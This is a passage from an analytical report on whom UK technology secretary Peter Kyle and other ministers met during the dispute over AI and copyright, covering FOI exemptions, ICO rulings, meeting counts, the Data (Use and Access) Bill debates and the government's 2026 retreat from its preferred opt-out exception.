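DSIT released only part of the material in both cases. It relied on eight exemptions in the Act, five of which require a public authority to weigh the public interest in disclosing information against the case for withholding it.

| Section of the Act | What it protects | DSIT's release | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Information already available elsewhere | June 2025 | No |
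| 23 | Information from security bodies | June 2025 | No |
| 24 | National security | June 2025 | Yes |
| 27 | International relations | June 2025 | Yes |
| 35 | The making of government policy | June 2025 | Yes |
| 36 | Candid advice and discussion | October 2024 | Yes |
| 40 | Personal data | Both | No |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Both | Yes |

In October 2024 DSIT argued that new ministers needed a "safe space" to receive frank advice, and that companies needed one to explain where they might want government support. It said companies might be less willing to invest if their commercial plans became public. In June 2025 it added that AI policy was still developing and that social media companies shared commercial details to help officials understand how they would tackle harmful content.

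The case for protecting a company's unpublished investment plans is strong, but the case for withholding what support it wants from the government is weaker, because outsiders need to know that to judge its influence. DSIT also gave its reasons for each exemption in general terms, without saying which passages of which document they covered. DSIT's *FOI2025-00300* page has seven of the eight papers listed in the reply, but not the briefing for the Amazon meeting.

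On 5 December 2025, more than 14 months after the original request, the Information Commissioner ruled on a complaint about the Amazon papers and upheld the department's use of sections 36 and 43, according to the summary in the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025). The complainant had not challenged the removal of personal data. The Commissioner normally judges a refusal by the circumstances when the authority made it, so the decision does not settle whether DSIT would still be entitled to refuse a new request.

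The Treasury faced a similar complaint about its meetings with Amazon on the £8 billion investment. On 12 January 2026 the Commissioner accepted the Treasury's reliance on sections 35 and 43 but found that it had broken the Act by answering late, according to the ICO's *HM Treasury* (2026). The Treasury had released more information when it reviewed its first decision and again during the Commissioner's investigation.

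## Whom Kyle met during the AI and copyright dispute

The released papers do not show whether Kyle talked to AI companies about copyright while the government was preparing its consultation. In DSIT's returns, his first listed meeting with the creative industries came after the consultation had closed and after he had held 29 one-to-one meetings with the eight large American companies.

### The entries that mention copyright

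Fifteen of those 29 meetings took place before the consultation opened on 17 December 2024, counting two entries with blank names that are probably Google's. Copyright does not appear in any of Kyle's 102 entries for July to December 2024, and neither does any trade body for music, film, publishing or the press. He did meet journalists from the BBC, the Financial Times and The Times, to discuss his priorities for the department. The closest to a creative-industry guest in DSIT's entries is Mark Read, then chief executive of the advertising group WPP, who attended the roundtable on AI growth on 10 December.

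The other 14 meetings took place while the consultation was open, starting with Meta on the first day. In those ten weeks Kyle also met chip makers, the European Space Agency and the National Farmers' Union, but DSIT lists no meeting with anyone representing artists, writers or publishers. His first listed meeting with such a representative was on 10 March 2025, 13 days after the consultation closed. Eight of his entries in DSIT's lists mention copyright, all dated that day or later.

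| Date in 2025 | Who attended | Subject in DSIT's return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Three MPs and 17 other people, for a creative industries roundtable | AI and copyright policy |
| 7 April | 13 newspaper publishers and the News Media Association | AI copyright policy |
| 16 April | Adobe | AI initiatives, data infrastructure, AI policy and copyright legislation |
| 28 April | Björn Ulvaeus, of the pop group ABBA | AI copyright policy and the Data (Use and Access) Bill |
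| 20 May | techUK | Digital identity, AI copyright and the Cyber Bill |
| 16 July | 24 organisations from both sides, and the culture secretary | AI and copyright |
| 23 July | 17 organisations from both sides, and the culture secretary | AI and copyright |
| 24 July | Name missing, probably Google | AI opportunities, AI copyright and regulation |

On its own, this list looks balanced. Three meetings were with creative people, three with technology companies or their trade body, and two with both. Adobe is hard to classify because it sells software to designers and photographers but also develops image-generating AI.

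In the entry for 10 March, DSIT listed the guests without their employers, so a search for UK Music does not find it, although Tom Kiehl, the trade body's chief executive, was there. Another guest, David Dinsmore of the newspaper publisher News UK, appears again on 16 June, three days before the Bill became law, in an entry about meetings with News UK and other parts of News Corp. DSIT gives no subject for those meetings, but they may well have covered copyright, in which case they would count as further meetings with the creative side.

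The blank entry for 24 July is probably Google's, for the same reason as the other blanks. Google had also attended the group meeting on copyright the day before. If so, this is the only one of Kyle's 41 one-to-one meetings with the eight companies to include copyright in its stated purpose.

### What "AI policy" might cover

Copyright may have come up more than once. On 10 February, 15 days before the consultation closed, Kyle met the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI separately, and DSIT lists AI policy as a subject of both meetings. Whether developers could train on published works without a licence was then one of the most disputed questions in British AI policy, so either man could easily have raised it. Tech.eu's account of the papers for those meetings mentions digital government and other subjects but not copyright.

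DSIT listed copyright as one of three topics in the techUK entry and at the end of a long list in the Adobe entry. Its absence from the 29 earlier entries is therefore some evidence, though weak, that it was not a main subject of those meetings. The published purpose of the Amazon call in September 2024 left out investment, which was on the agenda. DSIT described Kyle's meeting with Anthropic on 30 July 2025 only as "Meeting to discuss AI", which could cover almost any conversation between them.

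### Other ministers' meetings

Kyle's entries understate the creative industries' access to the government as a whole. On 17 September 2024, three months before the consultation opened, the ministers Feryal Clark and Chris Bryant held two roundtables on AI and copyright. According to Clark's entries in DSIT's return, 12 organisations attended one, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and techUK, and 14 attended the other, including UK Music, the Publishers Association, the actors' union Equity and the National Union of Journalists.

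The creative industries also had access to Bryant, a minister in both DSIT and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Within three weeks of the election, he had met the chair of the Creative Industries Council and held a roundtable with eight music organisations. DCMS ministers held their own meetings, including one between the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, and Sony Music on 14 October 2024, though its listed purpose, "music policy", is as vague as "AI policy" (DCMS, 2025). When asked whom DCMS ministers had consulted about the proposals, Bryant (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned roundtables and individual meetings with trade bodies and industry leaders but named none of them.

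Kyle himself relied on this division of labour on 27 February 2025, two days after the consultation closed. He said that he had concentrated on the technology side while colleagues with culture briefs also worked on the issue, according to LBC's *Tech Secretary will not be ‘forced’ to choose one side* (2025). He was responding to a protest that week in which many national newspapers printed the same campaign wrap around their front pages and more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of silent studios. Kyle said he was "really open minded" and would not let one side force him to choose between them. He also said that people who objected should have the right to opt out, the arrangement the protesters opposed.

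It is normal for a technology secretary to meet more technology companies than record labels, but the explanation understates Kyle's responsibility for copyright. Officials at the Intellectual Property Office, which is part of DSIT, led the work. Nandy could speak for the creative industries in government, but Kyle's department was in charge of the policy, and for eight months he had no listed meeting with the people who stood to lose most from it.

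### Questions that ministers did not answer

Before the transparency returns came out, members of both Houses tried to find out who had met whom. On 27 February a peer asked which AI companies and which creative companies and groups Kyle and his fellow ministers had met since July 2024. Patrick Vallance answered for the government on 13 March. He referred the peer to the ministers' returns and supplied a table of officials' meetings, which the peer had not asked for (Vallance, 2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*).

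According to the table, officials had 41 meetings with the creative industries, 34 with AI companies and 17 with both from October 2024 to February 2025. They had more meetings with the creative industries than with AI companies from October to December (24 to 14), but slightly fewer in January and February (17 to 20). These figures are hard to reconcile with the charge that the government listened only to technology companies. Officials draft the options and read the responses, so their meetings may affect the details of a policy more than a minister's half-hour with a chief executive.

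However, the figures are only DSIT's best estimate, and it is unclear whose meetings they count. A second question, tabled on 3 March, was about the number of meetings on AI and copyright held by ministers and officials in both departments. Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same numbers on 17 March but said they covered officials at DSIT and DCMS. Four days earlier he had said they covered DSIT. Both descriptions can be right only if DCMS officials never discussed the subject without someone from DSIT present, which seems unlikely for the department that sponsors the creative industries. If the figures cover only DSIT, the table leaves out some of the creative industries' meetings. Vallance added that departments did not routinely publish minutes of officials' meetings.

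On 27 March, an MP asked for the dates of Kyle's meetings with companies and with creators about AI and copyright. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied on 4 April that the quarterly returns listed ministers' meetings. The published returns then ran only to December 2024 and listed no meeting between Kyle and anyone about copyright. Going by DSIT's descriptions, a complete answer would have been one date, 10 March, which did not become public until 26 June.

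In a letter of 21 March to the chairs of two Commons select committees, Chi Onwurah and Caroline Dinenage, Kyle and Nandy (2025) wrote that they had "prioritised engagement around this crucial issue" and that ministers and officials had met the creative industries, the press and the AI sector before and during the consultation. The only examples they gave were the roundtables chaired by Bryant and Clark. The letter describes the two departments' engagement fairly but is generous to Kyle, whose own listed engagement on copyright consisted of one roundtable held 11 days earlier.

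### The Lords amendments and Kyle's regrets

The argument about access was most intense over the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led a campaign to add a transparency duty to the bill, and the Lords repeatedly voted for versions of it. The version that reached the Commons on 22 May 2025 would have entitled rights holders to "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which of their works AI developers had used and how they had obtained them. MPs had already voted down similar amendments twice. Democracy for Sale reported that a peer urged ministers during one of the Lords debates to "stop listening to the large tech companies in America". Maggie Jones called this charge unfair and unfounded.

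Kyle opened the Commons debate and asked MPs to reject the amendment a third time. His objections, as recorded in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), were mainly about drafting. He said the amendment contained no means of enforcement and would give the secretary of state powers without indicating how to use them, so each holder of the office might use them differently. He wanted a separate, comprehensive law, and promised working groups from both sectors on transparency, licensing and technical standards.

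Several Labour MPs were not convinced that this required leaving copyright protections out of the Bill. Polly Billington, who had been at the roundtable on 10 March, suggested including reserve powers in the Bill because the timing of a future law was uncertain. Dinenage objected that a later law would come too late for many of the UK's 2.5 million creative workers. Kyle's point about enforcement was reasonable, but it supported a stronger amendment as much as it supported having none, and he could not tell the House when the promised legislation would arrive.

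In the same speech, Kyle made his clearest concession at DSIT, saying he regretted that the consultation and the Bill had collided and that, by naming a preferred option, he had appeared to some to take a side "before everyone felt that they had been listened to". He had thought an opt-out might bring the two sides together but now accepted that it would not. He did not say he had listened to one side more than the other, though the entries for his meetings suggest why people might have thought so.

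The Guardian reported in April that ministers were preparing concessions after protests by artists including Elton John and Paul McCartney, and noted in May that some in the creative sector blamed Kyle personally for the plan. The pattern of his meetings changed over the same period, with seven of the eight entries that mention copyright dating from after the start of April. He had already met the creative industries once by then. Three large joint meetings followed his promise of working groups. At the first, on 16 July, about 15 of the 24 organisations came from the creative industries and five were technology companies. Kendall chaired the third with Nandy on 16 September, after Kyle had left the post.

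### The Guardian's count for all ministers

In January 2026 a further Guardian investigation found that technology companies and their lobbyists had attended ministers' meetings at least 639 times over two years, more than three times as often as copyright campaigners. According to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), the investigation also found that large technology companies had dozens of discussions with ministers about digital policy and regulation, while child safety groups had a small fraction of that number.

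Neither comparison is specific to Kyle. The 639 figure covers ministers in every department under both a Conservative and a Labour government, and the eight large companies' 79 attendances at his meetings would make up only about an eighth of it. Some gap is also to be expected, because the industry sees ministers about data centres, public contracts, tax and online safety, while the people it is compared with campaign on one subject. It is not clear from the total how many of the 639 involved copyright.

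Attendance totals can also hide a difference in access. If each of the 17 non-MPs at the 10 March roundtable counts as one attendance, the creative industries had about 55 at Kyle's meetings on copyright, compared with the eight companies' 79 on all subjects, a far smaller gap than three to one. But nearly all of the 55 were at four large group meetings. Ulvaeus and Dinsmore are the only people from music or newspapers whom DSIT lists as meeting Kyle outside a group or a press interview, while the eight companies had 41 one-to-one meetings.

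### What became of the opt-out exception

The two Houses eventually compromised. The government agreed to publish an economic assessment of its four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI by 18 March 2026, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026). The Act therefore contained neither the exception the government had preferred nor the duty the Lords had voted for.

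Ministers dropped the opt-out exception as their preferred option in the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on the deadline. They cited the strength of opinion in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid change in the industry and abroad. Most of the 11,520 responses came from the creative side, many of them based on template letters, and only 3% of respondents supported the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Kendall said the government no longer had a preferred option, but the law firm Osborne Clarke pointed out that all the options, including the opt-out exception, remained open.

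On transparency, the government proposed to work with industry on best practice and to keep watching the rules in other countries, and it was still doing so in late 2026. In August it gave much the same answer to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty of disclosure and had gathered more than 10,000 signatures. It was also unclear who was in charge. The letterhead of Narayan (2026) shows that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was by then writing from the Cabinet Office. World IP Review had reported his promotion under the headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* (2026). On 13 October, in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's letter *AI and copyright* (2026), Dinenage asked the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, which department now led on AI and copyright. She also asked about a consultation on digital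 replicas of people's voices and faces that the government had planned for the summer.

The companies met Kyle far more often than their opponents did, but they lost to a public campaign by musicians, newspapers and peers and did not get their exception, so access alone did not decide policy. The exception was also probably not written to the companies' specifications. Some in the AI and research sectors opposed it as more restrictive than the rules elsewhere, and the consultation included a broader exception, without an opt-out, that would have suited developers better. The EU already had exceptions for data mining, so ministers could have thought of one without a private meeting.

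The critics have a better case on the department's choice of a preferred option and on transparency. Kyle's department settled on that option while he was regularly meeting developers and had no listed meeting with creative bodies, and he later admitted that announcing it had been a mistake. On transparency, technology companies asked the consultation for high-level commitments led by industry. Best practice developed with industry is much closer to that than to the legal duty the creative industries requested. Kyle may have opposed the duty for the reasons he gave in the Commons, and his successors may have had other reasons, but two years after the consultation opened, AI developers in the UK still did not have to disclose what they trained on.
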